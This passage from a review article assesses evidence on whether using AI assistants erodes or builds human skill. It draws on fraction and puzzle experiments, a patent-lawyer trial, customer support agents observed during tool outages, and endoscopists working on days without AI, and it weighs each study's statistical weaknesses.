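The evidence for a difference in how often people gave up is weaker. The difference was 3 points in the repeated trial, which could be luck, and 7 points in the reading trial, which probably was not. Liu and colleagues suggest that once people have seen an AI finish a problem in seconds, doing one by hand feels slower and more tiresome. They also think people who never struggle through a problem don't find out what they are capable of. Both ideas are plausible, but the trials did not test either. Participants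 also faced no consequences for skipping a problem, whereas an employee who leaves a customer's question unanswered would.

In the repeated trial, 61% of the AI group said afterwards that they had mainly asked for answers, and those participants solved 65% of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. The 12% who said they had not used the assistant solved 89%.

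The 12-point lead of people who ignored the assistant can't come from the AI, because they did the same work as the control group. They were probably better at fractions or more motivated, although the three easy problems at the start had not shown it. If so, the people who asked for answers were probably weaker to begin with, which would explain some of their low score. Liu and colleagues call these comparisons cross-sectional and do not claim that asking for answers caused the whole difference. Their main analyses used the pretest to screen people and compare the groups, not to test whether weaker participants lost more.

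### Answers on request

Bastani and colleagues tested answers against hints more fairly by giving different students different assistants. High-school students practised mathematics with an open GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that guided them and held back full solutions, or with no AI. Those with the open chatbot did better in practice than those without AI, but worse in a later exam that everyone took unaided. Liu and colleagues say the guided version partly repaired this damage, while Maier and colleagues say it prevented it. Neither reports that students with the guided version beat those without AI in the exam, and both give only the average effect, not separate effects for weaker and stronger students.

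An assistant that refuses to give the answer can protect learning, but Maier and colleagues cite evidence that this can discourage weaker learners and that people find ways around the restriction. It would also be odd to impose a guided tutor at work, where the employer usually wants the answer. Maier and colleagues therefore let the assistant give answers and tried to influence what people asked it for.

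An experiment in August 2026 had 704 British adults practise ten fraction problems and then solve six without help. The assistant offered guidance by default and gave a full solution only when someone asked for one. People who had only this assistant solved 62% of the test problems, compared with 65% for those with no AI, a difference well within the range of chance.

Maier and colleagues suggest that their results differed because participants had to ask for answers. Fewer than 40% of their participants requested a complete answer, whereas 61% in the American trial said that getting answers was their main use. In the school experiment, most students' conversations with the open chatbot also included a request for a complete answer. Another possible reason is that Maier and colleagues warned participants that they would be tested without the assistant, while Liu and colleagues removed theirs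 without warning.

The two results may not conflict. With about 140 people in each group, the margin of error on the 3-point difference is about 8 points either way, so a true loss of 6 points, as in the American repeat, would also fit the British data.

After each problem, some of the British participants also saw a short text that a language model had written from their chat history. It described how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to watch for next, but did not tell them what to do. Other participants earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had asked for nothing more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. The points had no monetary value. Another group received both the text and the points.

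The feedback helped people solve more test problems, but the points did not. People with feedback requested fewer full answers and solved roughly 65% of the test problems, against 60% for people who had the assistant without feedback. After asking for one full answer, people without feedback asked for another on the next problem 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with feedback. The points discouraged people from using the assistant, even for its useful hints, and those who received points alone solved 58%.

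Feedback only brought people back to the level of the control group, so its benefit is best understood as preventing a loss. The evidence for that benefit is also borderline, because Maier and colleagues predicted the direction in advance and used a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would just miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. They did not measure people's skill at fractions beforehand, but they did ask how confident people felt. Less confident people requested more answers and did worse on the test, but the effect of the feedback did not depend detectably on confidence.

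### Paying for help and trying first

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 American graduates puzzles in which five clues determine the order of six objects. People worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without an assistant, then alone again. Each request to the assistant revealed the correct position of one randomly chosen object. People earned one point for each solved puzzle and lost either 0.1 or 0.18 points per request, depending on their group. Points were converted into a small cash bonus.

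With practice, all three groups placed more objects correctly per minute. The average improvement was 1.95 for people without the assistant, 1.66 for those who paid a high price for its help and 1.32 for those who paid a low price. The low-price group asked for help about twice as often as the high-price group. In the final round all three groups were equally accurate, but the low-price group took 112 seconds per puzzle and the group without the assistant took 92.

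Prices were assigned at random, so self-selection into groups does not explain this pattern. The evidence is still weak, because a gap as large as the one between cheap help and no help would occur by chance about one time in ten. A higher price reduced requests for help, as the points did in the British experiment, where fewer requests did not come with better scores.

What people did before asking may matter more than how often they asked. For each puzzle, Wu and colleagues calculated the share of the time that a person spent working alone before the first request. Someone who thinks for 60 seconds, asks, and finishes 20 seconds later has a share of 75%, and someone who never asks has 100%. They then fitted a statistical model that separates a person's underlying skill from the noise in any one score. Its estimate is

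change in skill = 0.668 − 0.531 × initial skill + 0.125 × share of time alone

where zero stands for the average initial skill and the average share. A person who is average in both improves by 0.668. A person who starts one unit lower improves by 1.199, because beginners have more room to improve.

The coefficient for time spent working alone is small and positive, with a likely range of 0.002 to 0.246. In the model, one extra minute alone in the 20-minute session is associated with answers that are 1.5% more accurate and 2.5% faster in the final round. When Wu and colleagues used the number of requests instead of time alone, they found no such link. A person who makes five requests late, after a real attempt, seems to learn about as much as one who makes none. But people chose how much of the session to work alone, and the model adjusts for their initial skill but not their patience.

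In a chess study cited by Wu and colleagues, Poulidis and colleagues similarly found that the effect of AI help depended on whether it prescribed moves or only directed players' attention.

Using AI can also leave people better at working without it. In a trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, law students who used AI early on later did better without it than students who had not used it. This doesn't fit the idea that AI help always reduces learning. It does fit the two developers who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood, much as students have long learned by studying worked examples.

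### Weaker and stronger participants

Only one of these experiments directly shows how the unaided result depends on baseline skill. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, gave the same kind of puzzle to 132 American graduates and split them at the median by their performance in the opening round. Some then had an assistant that could reveal one object per puzzle, others had one that could reveal three, and the rest had none.

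The table shows how people did in the final round, without help, in correct objects per minute.

| | Initially weaker | Initially stronger | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.36 | 4.82 | 1.46 |
| AI that reveals three objects | 2.63 | 5.19 | 2.56 |

The assistant that revealed three objects made no difference on average, but weaker participants lost ability and stronger ones gained it. After the AI was removed, the gap between them was wider than it would have been if they had never used it. In the earlier experiments, which measured people while they were using the AI, weaker workers usually gained most and the gap narrowed.

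The likely reason is how people used the help. The weaker participants asked for help on 37% of puzzles, compared with 22% for the stronger ones, and spent less of their time thinking alone. They were also more likely to say they had found a strategy, although they were doing worse. By comparison, the assistant that revealed one object did not help people while they had it, and the weaker participants did significantly worse afterwards than similar people without AI.

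These numbers are uncertain because each cell of the table represents only about twenty people. Wu and colleagues report that the gap is statistically clearer with the assistant than without it, but this does not quite show that the assistant widened the gap. A larger trial might well find a smaller difference, or none.

In the puzzle experiment that varied the price of help, people with less initial skill improved more, but the analysis did not test whether the assistant changed this pattern. The idea that beginners lose most from AI help is common in discussions of training, but for now it rests on one small puzzle experiment and the reasonable guess that weaker people delegate more.

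Weaker participants may also be slower to notice a problem. According to Maier and colleagues, the students with the open chatbot did not recognise that their exam performance had suffered. But the developers who used AI rated their own learning lower than the control group did, so some people can tell when they have learned less. Managers can misjudge ability too. When Wu and colleagues predicted people's final unaided scores from their middle-round scores, the predictions were too high for those who had used the assistant and too low for those who had not.

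### From minutes to months

People don't forget fractions in ten minutes, so these experiments measure something closer to lost practice than to skill erosion. In the fraction trials, the control group had just warmed up on 11 or 12 problems, while many of the AI users had spent that time copying. Part of the gap is therefore improvement that the AI users missed.

The results can't be scaled up to longer use by multiplication either. If every ten minutes of help lowered performance by another 0.2 SD, someone who used an assistant for ten minutes a day would lose a full standard deviation in a working week and about fifty in a year, which is absurd. The effect must fade between sessions or level off. It might fade entirely overnight, or it might settle at a loss that matters, because the person turns to the assistant sooner each time and practises less. Liu and colleagues fear the second outcome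 but say they cannot tell from their trials which one happens.

The experiments on adults all tested people in the same session, so a delayed test would help show whether the losses last. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework still did worse later, which suggests that the losses may not fade quickly.

Short experiments are more informative about missed skill formation. Developers often pick up a library in an afternoon, so an hour with Trio is a fair sample of how they learn, and the AI users' 17-point deficit on a quiz straight afterwards is a real difference in what they learned. The difference may not last, because the AI users might catch up the next time they need Trio, particularly if the code breaks and they have to find out why.

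The tasks also had single correct answers, and most participants were new to them or years out of practice. An experienced professional has habits and tacit knowledge that ten minutes of AI use won't disturb, but may have more ability to lose over a year. Testing that requires studying professionals doing their own work over a much longer period of AI use. The patent lawyers, who wrote drafts with the AI and did a review without it, used it for three months.

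## Randomised trials that last for months

A patent's claims are the sentences that define what it protects, and lawyers need years of supervised practice to write claims that stand up in court. Other specialists can grade claims without knowing who wrote them, which makes patent law a good place to test whether AI changes a professional's skill. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the patent trial, which ended with a test that every participant took without the AI.

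### How the trial worked

The lawyers worked at American firms that Google regularly hires for patent work. According to Park (2026), *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a summary on a Korean software developers' forum, the researchers invited 24 firms, 11 agreed, and those firms put forward 156 lawyers. The 133 who completed the introductory stage entered the trial. Within each firm, the researchers split the lawyers into halves by experience, then randomly assigned those in each half to the tool or the control group. In total, 90 lawyers received the tool and 43 served as controls.

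The tool was InFlow, a writing assistant that Google had not released. It could rewrite a selected passage, insert text that fitted the surrounding document, give feedback from the viewpoint of an editor, an expert or a reader, and search for inconsistencies using rules that the lawyer set. Google updated it several times during the trial, between May 2025 and February 2026. Lawyers in the control group kept their usual legal software and got InFlow after the trial ended.

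Everyone had three tasks to do, and not everyone did them.

| Task | Who could use AI | Controls who finished | AI group who finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a patent, after 10 days | AI group | 35 of 43 | 70 of 90 |
| Draft a harder patent, after 90 days | AI group | 31 of 43 | 67 of 90 |
| Review a flawed draft, after 90 days | Nobody | 29 of 43 | 62 of 90 |

For the drafts, lawyers received an imaginary inventor's notes and drawings. They wrote a description of the invention and five to seven dependent claims, which add detail to a main claim. They had two hours for the first draft and a combined four hours for the second draft and the review.

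The review imitated redlining, a routine part of the job in which a lawyer corrects a colleague's document and adds comments. Patent lawyers look for problems such as "patent profanity", words like "must" and "essential" that needlessly narrow the client's rights. Each lawyer corrected the title, field, background, summary and claims of a draft full of errors of substance and style, then wrote five to ten comments on the draft's strengths and weaknesses.

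Two attorneys from a firm outside the trial graded each piece of work without knowing who had used AI. Their scores had a correlation of 0.47 to 0.59, so roughly half of the variation in one grader's scores was not shared by the other's. This disagreement doesn't favour either group, but it makes the average score of a small group less reliable.

### Drafts with AI, reviews without it

Junior lawyers (those with less than seven years' experience) gained more than seniors on the drafts, as weaker workers did in most of the short experiments. The average improvement was similar on both occasions (0.34 and 0.38 SD), so there is little sign that three months of practice made the lawyers better at using InFlow, though the second task was harder.

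The review gave a different pattern. Seniors who had used InFlow for three months scored 0.45 SD higher than senior controls. If scores follow a bell curve, the median senior in the AI group would do better than about 67% of senior controls. Juniors showed no average gain. Across all the lawyers the AI group was 0.32 SD ahead, according to The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter about work and education. These figures fit together. Of the 91 lawyers who finished the review, 24 were juniors and 67 were seniors, and

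(67 × 0.45 + 24 × 0) ÷ 91 = 0.33

On average, the lawyers who had worked with AI for three months did not get worse at reviewing patents and may have improved. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that regular AI use quickly erodes professional skill.

The average for juniors hides a difference in spread. In Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, Autor and Rodchenko report that juniors who had used AI got both more strong scores and more low scores than the junior controls. According to Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, they take this as a sign that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

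### Equal performance, unequal skill

Autor told Fortune that AI is "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*). He means that juniors' drafts caught up somewhat with seniors' while both had the tool, but seniors pulled further ahead on work they did without it.

The skill gap between juniors and seniors can widen without anybody losing skill. Suppose that after three months of ordinary work juniors would score 50 on a review and seniors 70. If AI leaves the juniors at 50 and lifts the seniors to 75, the gap grows from 20 points to 25. The gap would grow just as much if AI left the seniors at 70 and lowered the juniors to 45. The reported averages look like the first case. Junior AI users did about as well as junior controls, who had spent the same three months learning the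 job in the usual way. So the trial found neither skill erosion nor missed skill formation among juniors on average. Headlines about juniors failing to improve are easy to misread. The juniors with AI did not improve more than the controls, but without an earlier test, nobody knows how much either group improved.

Autor's explanation is that only people who already had "foundational mental models" of the work could turn the tool into lasting skill. This could happen because AI gives drafters more practice at reviewing, since a lawyer who asks InFlow for a claim then has to read it critically. A senior lawyer notices that the word "essential" will cause trouble in court and deletes it, while a junior may not notice and so learns nothing from the mistake. If this is right, AI complements tacit knowledge, because people need some already to learn from the tool.

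Another possible explanation is that the test was better at picking up improvement in seniors than in juniors. The researchers describe the review as similar to the judgement work that seniors usually do without AI. Juniors mostly need to learn drafting.

Chess players' records are also evidence against the idea that only experts learn from machines. Yao cites a study by Gaessler and Piezunka in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, with most of the gain going to lower-rated players. However, a chess computer replaces the opponent and the player still has to think of the moves, whereas InFlow could write the claim for the user.

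### Seven junior controls

Only 7 of the 24 juniors who finished the review were controls. The uncertainty in the difference between two groups' averages, measured in SDs, is roughly

margin of error = 2 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups.

| Comparison | AI group | Controls | Reported effect | Rough margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 17 | 7 | none on average | ±0.9 SD |
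| Seniors | 45 | 22 | +0.45 SD | ±0.5 SD |
| Seniors' effect minus juniors' effect | – | – | about 0.45 SD | ±1.0 SD |

The juniors' result is compatible with a large gain, a large loss or no effect. Its margin of error includes a loss as big as the 17-point gap (0.738 SD) among the developers who learned Trio. The seniors' gain is borderline statistically significant. The difference between seniors and juniors, which is the basis for the word "disequalizer", is less than half its margin of error.

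These are rough calculations. Autor and colleagues account for which firm the lawyers came from, which can make their estimates more precise, but this can't do much to offset having only seven people in a group.

The wider spread among juniors has the same weakness. Each junior control is 14% of the control group, so one person's good or bad afternoon noticeably changes the group's results. Larger groups also tend to include more extreme scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 17 people are typically about 3.6 SD apart, compared with about 2.7 SD for 7 people, even when AI has no effect. Autor and Rodchenko compare the juniors using histograms, which adjust for group size, but a histogram of seven people is very rough.

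The idea that juniors split into two types is still plausible, because other evidence supports it. The developers who questioned the assistant learned far more about Trio than those who had it fix their code. Yao looked for a similar split over several years in the records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. The records don't show who used AI, so Yao looked for its probable signs: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick corrections.

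After ChatGPT came out, Codeforces users whose practice showed this pattern one SD more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points, about 6% of the average gain. Among users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI, the link was smaller and could be due to chance. Among recent entrants who reached the main university contest, those whose practice had moved further towards the pattern were in teams that scored higher, although that result is borderline. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds let through people who practise with AI and keep out people who let AI do the practice for them. The study wasn't an experiment, and a programmer who solves everything first time may simply be good, so it only loosely supports the reading of the patent trial.

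### Missing lawyers and a missing first test

Of the 133 lawyers, 42 did not finish the review. The dropout rates were similar, at 33% of controls (14 of 43) and 31% of the AI group (28 of 90). This is reassuring, because a tool that annoyed people or made the tasks much easier would probably have produced different rates. But different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group. Perhaps the busiest lawyers left the control group, while those who disliked InFlow left the AI group. Among juniors, one or two such departures could change the result.

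An unaided review at the start would have helped with most of these problems. It would have shown whether the juniors with low scores at the end started out weak, and whether those who left differed from those who stayed. It would also have allowed more precise estimates. If scores on the two reviews had a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first would multiply every margin of error in the table by √(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.71. The margin for juniors would drop from 0.9 SD to about 0.64 SD, which is still wide.

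Autor's registered plan came closer to this because it included a review of sample drafts in the first round as well as the last. A first review without AI, ten days into the trial, would have been nearly as good as a test on day one. In the trial itself, lawyers did the review only at the end. The plan also allowed for up to 350 lawyers, more than two and a half times as many as took part.

The researchers also planned to compare real patents: at least five earlier ones from each firm and new ones that the lawyers wrote for Google during the trial. They would count how many rounds of review each patent needed, and Google's patent lawyers would grade the patents without knowing which came from AI users. Autor and colleagues' main results come from the tests with imaginary inventors, which are better controlled but cover only a few hours of each lawyer's work.

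The analysis separates juniors from seniors at seven years of experience, but the public registration mentions "junior and expert" associates without giving a number of years. Researchers used a different split for the randomisation, drawing lots separately for lawyers above and below the median experience *in their own firm*. Google's in-house lawyers had advised that seven years is the industry convention, and it seems a sensible choice. Still, a cutoff at five or ten years would have moved people in or out of a group of 24, and a finding that holds only at one cutoff would be much less convincing.

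These departures from the plan mostly made the trial less informative. I don't see how they would have biased the results.

### What the review measured

An AI wrote the flawed draft that the lawyers corrected. The AI group had spent three months reading AI text and may have learned its typical faults, such as repetition, confident vagueness or overuse of certain words. Part of the seniors' advantage might therefore come from familiarity with this kind of text, and the advantage might shrink if they reviewed a human trainee's draft. Recognising these faults is still useful, since lawyers will see more and more AI drafts, but it is a narrower skill than legal judgement.

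The more important gap is that nobody in the AI group had to draft without AI at the end. InFlow took over drafting, so that skill should decline most from lack of practice. Someone could become better at reviewing and worse at drafting in the same three months, and the trial provides evidence only about reviewing.

Three months is also short for this profession. A junior who needs years to learn to write a good claim might fall behind too slowly for any test after 90 days to detect. Nordqvist makes the same point about careers in general.

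### Google's part in the trial

Google ran the study, paid its direct costs, supplied the tool and employed six of the seven authors. Autor, the seventh, is a professor at MIT and a visiting fellow at Google. Lichtenberg reports that, according to the paper, MIT's human-subjects committee judged MIT not to be engaged in the research, while Google's representatives described it as independent research that Autor did as part of his fellowship. Google was also a client of the firms, which may have made their lawyers more willing to keep using a Google product. The registration gives "Google product user acquisition goals" as one reason for putting twice as many lawyers in the AI group as in the control group.

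Blind grading does not prevent bias in choosing the tasks, dividing juniors from seniors or deciding which results to emphasise. But a company hoping to sell AI to law firms has little reason to report that junior lawyers learned nothing extra from it. Google benefits more from the overall result, that AI users reviewed better on average. A replication by people with no stake in the tool would be more useful than further argument about motives.

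### Grocery shoppers with a wayfinding tool

A much bigger field experiment took place at Instacart, an American grocery delivery company whose freelance shoppers collect customers' orders in supermarkets. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration in Gig Work* studies a "wayfinding" tool that uses machine learning to help shoppers find products. This is an older sort of AI than a chatbot. The skill it helps with is partly tacit, since a shopper who knows a supermarket well can walk to the right shelf without being able to draw a map.

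Nearly 6,000 shoppers took part, according to *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* (2026), a press release from INFORMS, the association that publishes the research. The tool made them more productive, improved their service and made their work more flexible. Experience strongly affected who benefited, and INFORMS concludes that workers do best when AI is combined with experience instead of replacing it.

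That conclusion differs from the short experiments, which usually found that novices gained most. This may be because shoppers were free to ignore the tool. A gig company can't easily make workers use its software, so the benefit depends on who uses it and who can tell when its directions are wrong. Copying an answer in a writing task requires much less of the worker.

The experiment is less helpful on whether shoppers learned. *AI and Worker Learning* (2024), an earlier paper on a field experiment at Instacart, set out to study workers' learning curves, or how performance improves with experience. But a learning curve recorded while the tool is on mixes learning the shop with learning to follow the tool's directions. Suppose that after 100 orders a shopper with the tool finds each product in 60 seconds, and one without it takes 70. The first shopper may know the shop better, or may know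 it worse and be good at following directions. To find out which, the company would have to turn the tool off for a few shifts and time both shoppers again. The published experiment deals with assisted performance, meaning shoppers' performance and work patterns when they have the tool.

### Low-skilled workers after months of AI use

No completed randomised trial appears to have measured workers' skill, given AI to some of the least skilled for months, and then tested them without it. The study of junior patent lawyers comes closest, but they were trained professionals put forward by their firms, and the researchers grouped them by years of experience instead of measured skill. In the Kenyan study, business owners had an AI assistant for five months, but the researchers measured revenue and profit, not what the owners could do once the assistant was gone. Evidence on endoscopists and customer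 support agents working without their AI comes from workplace records, with no random assignment.

So the workers whose output AI raises most in short experiments are also the ones whose lasting skill researchers have tested least.

*AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, describes an ongoing experiment at a large technology firm that began in June 2024 and is due to end on 31 December 2026. Its outcomes include how often employees pitch to customers and win business, how many leave, and their "subsequent learning", with separate results by skill and length of service. How useful it is for studying skill erosion will depend on whether the researchers measure that learning with the tool switched off.

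## Records from workplaces that adopted AI

Employers that adopt AI keep records such as how many customers each agent helped or how many patients were found to have a growth. These records let researchers study more people than most experiments do, and in their real jobs. But employers rarely choose at random who gets a tool and when, so something else may explain any change that follows. The three cases here are useful because people who were used to a tool then had to work without it, for a few hours, on certain days or for good.

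### Customer support agents with suggested replies

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, at a large American firm that sells business software. They answered questions from small American businesses by text chat, often about payroll, tax or account access. A chat took about 40 minutes.

The tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-3 and suggested replies and links to the firm's technical documents while an agent chatted. The agent could send, edit or ignore each suggestion. The developers trained the tool on past chats and gave extra weight to those of the best agents, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues think it passes on some of those agents' tacit knowledge.

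Agents got the tool gradually, mostly between autumn 2020 and winter 2021. Each agent first needed a three-hour online training session, which only two people at the AI company could teach, so members of the same team got access at different times. On average, 5% of a team had the tool in October 2020 and 70% had it in January 2021. Because access was staggered, the researchers can subtract the change among similar agents who were still waiting for the tool, much as they would subtract the change in a control group in the ideal study.

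Agents resolved about 2.0 problems an hour before they got the tool and 2.5 afterwards. After accounting for each agent's usual performance, the calendar month and time in the job, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the tool raised the rate by 0.30 problems an hour, or 15%. Most of the gain was in speed. Chats were 3.7 minutes shorter and agents handled more of them at once, while customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved hardly changed on average.

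Managers tended to choose good agents to train first, and agents who never got the tool resolved only 1.7 problems an hour. Adjusting for each agent's usual performance removes steady differences between agents, but not the bias from managers picking people who were already improving. As a check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used only the date the tool first reached an agent's company, office and team, and estimated a larger gain of 0.55 problems an hour. The firm had also run a randomised pilot with about 50 agents, which gave similar results, but the researchers had no data on its control group and had to compare the pilot's AI users with everyone else.

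### Gains at the bottom and small losses at the top

The researchers ranked agents' baseline skill by their speed, share of problems solved and customer satisfaction over the three months before they got the tool. With the tool, the weakest fifth resolved 36% more problems an hour, while the strongest fifth showed no significant change. Agents in their first month resolved 0.7 more problems an hour, while those with more than a year in the job showed no gain. New agents who had the tool from the start resolved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a level that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

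Because the ranking used recent performance, regression to the mean could exaggerate this pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore plotted the raw results for the weakest, middle and strongest thirds. Productivity rose in all three, even the strongest, where regression to the mean alone would be expected to lower it.

The tool also helped most where an agent lacked practice. It shortened chats by about 10% on the most common topics, which even beginners know how to handle, and by 14% on moderately rare ones. On the rarest topics it shortened them by only 11%, probably because its training data also had few examples of those topics.

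The strongest agents solved a slightly smaller share of problems once they had the tool, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Regression to the mean could explain part of this, since the researchers had picked these agents partly for their high quality scores, and the check by thirds covered only problems solved per hour. But the agents with the longest service also had small losses in quality. The researchers had grouped them by time in the job, not by past scores, so regression to the mean is less likely to explain their losses.

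Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that AI suggestions distract the best agents, or tempt them to send an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. Agents followed 38% of suggestions on average, and the best agents, like the others, followed more over time. This reliance could eventually harm the tool too, because its developers train it on the best agents' chats, but the researchers found no decline in its quality during the study. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) also reports signs that AI disrupted top agents' work in a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service. Chats there became faster and customers gave higher ratings, but the experiment detected no fall in the number of customers who had to contact the company again.

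Customers also wrote more politely, and their requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter, from about 6% of chats. New agents with the tool were less likely to leave, although the firm may have given the tool to people it expected to stay.

The April 2023 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues covered 5,179 agents and reported a gain of 14%, or 34% for beginners. The journal version covers 5,172 agents and reports a gain of 15%, with 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents and 36% for the weakest fifth. The wording changed more than the numbers. According to the 2023 abstract, the tool had minimal impact on the best agents and "may lead to worker learning". The journal abstract reports small declines in the quality of the best agents' work, and the journal text describes the learning as durable.

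### Support agents during outages

The evidence for learning comes mostly from times when the tool broke down. These outages lasted from a few minutes to a few hours and did not affect everyone. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer's load test crashed the system, and the share of chats without suggestions jumped from the usual 30–40% to almost 100%. Nobody had planned the outages as tests, and agents had no chance to prepare, so their performance during an outage is a rough measure of how well they worked without the tool.

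During outages, the agents' chats were 15 to 25% shorter than before the tool arrived, which suggests that they had learned from the tool and were not only relying on it. After one month with the tool, agents were hardly faster during outages than they had been before it arrived, but after three months they were clearly faster. The improvement came from agents who had followed many of the tool's suggestions in their first month, and those who had mostly ignored them got no faster during outages.

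Brynjolfsson and colleagues think agents learned by trying the AI's suggestions and seeing how customers reacted. An agent who would never have thought to pause and sum up the problem could find out that customers like it. Before they had the AI, the agents' training consisted of short weekly meetings, in which a busy manager might tell them to be quicker without explaining how.

This test has several weaknesses. Chats were only 10 to 15% shorter when the tool was working, so taken literally, the figures mean that agents did better without it. More likely, the estimates are rough because outages are rare, or customers had different problems at those times. The researchers could measure only the length of these chats, because they had no record of whether each one solved the problem, and an agent who gives up sooner also has shorter chats. Agents chose how closely to follow the suggestions,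 and keen learners may have followed more of them. The researchers also didn't split the results by baseline skill, so the outages don't show whether the weakest agents, who gained the most with the tool, kept the most without it.

The study also looked at whether weaker agents began to write like the best ones. It used software to convert each agent's messages into numbers that represent their meaning, then scored the similarity between messages from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (same meaning). The similarity between strong and weak agents stayed at about 0.55 without the tool but rose to 0.61 with it. An agent's own messages in successive months scored 0.67, so the tool closed about half of the gap between 0.55 and 0.67. The weaker agents changed their writing more than the stronger ones did.

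This is weaker evidence of learning than the outages, because the agents wrote these messages with the tool switched on. They sent more than a third of its suggestions word for word or nearly so, so their writing would have converged even if nobody had learned anything. The researchers also sorted agents without the tool into strong and weak again every month, while agents with the tool kept the label they had when it arrived. Such labels go out of date as luck evens out, which would make the strong and weak agents with the tool look more alike over time. Comparing what agents wrote during outages would have been a better test.

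### Endoscopists on days without AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from much more experienced people. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience. The AI system marks possible polyps on the video screen while the doctor examines the bowel. Four Polish centres installed it in late 2021 for a trial that used it on some days and not on others. The researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation, then compared the AI-free examinations from the following months with those from the three months before installation.

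The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without it afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (likely range 1.6 to 10.5). The drop matters because doctors who detect more adenomas prevent more cancers.

On days when the AI was on, doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients, a higher rate than on AI-free days but lower than before the AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues conclude that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI, because doctors in the comparison groups may already have lost some of their skill through using it. However, AI of this kind has raised detection by about 8 percentage points in randomised trials, so a rate below the old one even with AI suggests that something else had changed at the centres, on both AI and AI-free days. Across all days after the system was introduced,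 detection was 24.0% (331 of 1,382).

### Objections to the Polish study, and the replies

The patients examined before and after the AI arrived were probably different. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the spare capacity to examine patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations of the kind studied before the AI arrived and 1,382 after. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that doctors with nearly twice the work could have been more tired or hurried. But if the extra examinations replaced screening, the total workload may have risen much less, so the suspension is a stronger reason to suspect a change in patients than a change in workload.

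Budzyń and colleagues reply that the later group contained more men and more people under sedation, both of which should raise detection. But the later patients were also slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and the doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones. The drop remains after adjusting for sex and age, but the age adjustment only accounts for whether a patient was at least 60. The researchers also didn't know why more than a third of the patients had been referred.

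Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study by Budzyń and colleagues lacks withdrawal times, which Budzyń and colleagues also list as a limitation. Doctors do most of their inspection while pulling the endoscope out, and they tend to find more when they take longer. Without these times, we can't tell whether the Polish doctors looked less carefully or just more briefly. Zhou also notes that detection was below the American target of 35%, so the result may not carry over to American doctors.

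The objection about secondary outcomes is weaker than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas per examination also fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, in line with the main result. The fall was not statistically significant, but a difference at least that large would arise only about 7% of the time if there were no real change. Doctors did not appear to miss more of the dangerous growths. They found 0.062 advanced adenomas per examination before AI was introduced and 0.063 afterwards, and six cancers before and eight afterwards. However, these growths are so rare that the study could easily have missed a moderate change.

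The drop was also uneven. Detection fell from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, which could be luck, and from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women. If the women had kept their old rate, the overall figure would have fallen by about 2 points instead of 6. Nobody has a good explanation for why AI would affect women so much more, and a change at one or two centres could have produced the same pattern. Detection fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean.

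Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist interviewed in The Hospitalist, said his own rate might vary by 8% or more by chance in so small a sample. That is a good reason to ignore the results for individual doctors, who each did around 40 examinations per period, but it is less of a problem for the total.

Budzyń and colleagues defend their finding by arguing that the drop occurred at all four centres, that most of the doctors did worse, and that such experienced people would be unlikely to change much in a few months for other reasons. They suspect that doctors who expect help become less motivated and focused, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less far over the screen when AI was marking polyps. Osmani doubts that people with 27 years' experience can lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. A doctor used to waiting for the marker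 may search less on a day without it but still be able to search well.

In a letter with the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make the related suggestion that doctors' attention shifts when a tool takes over part of their job. They recommend that hospitals record performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice without it. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say their study was designed to generate hypotheses, and they call for rigorous trials to test them.

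### Follow-up studies of colonoscopy

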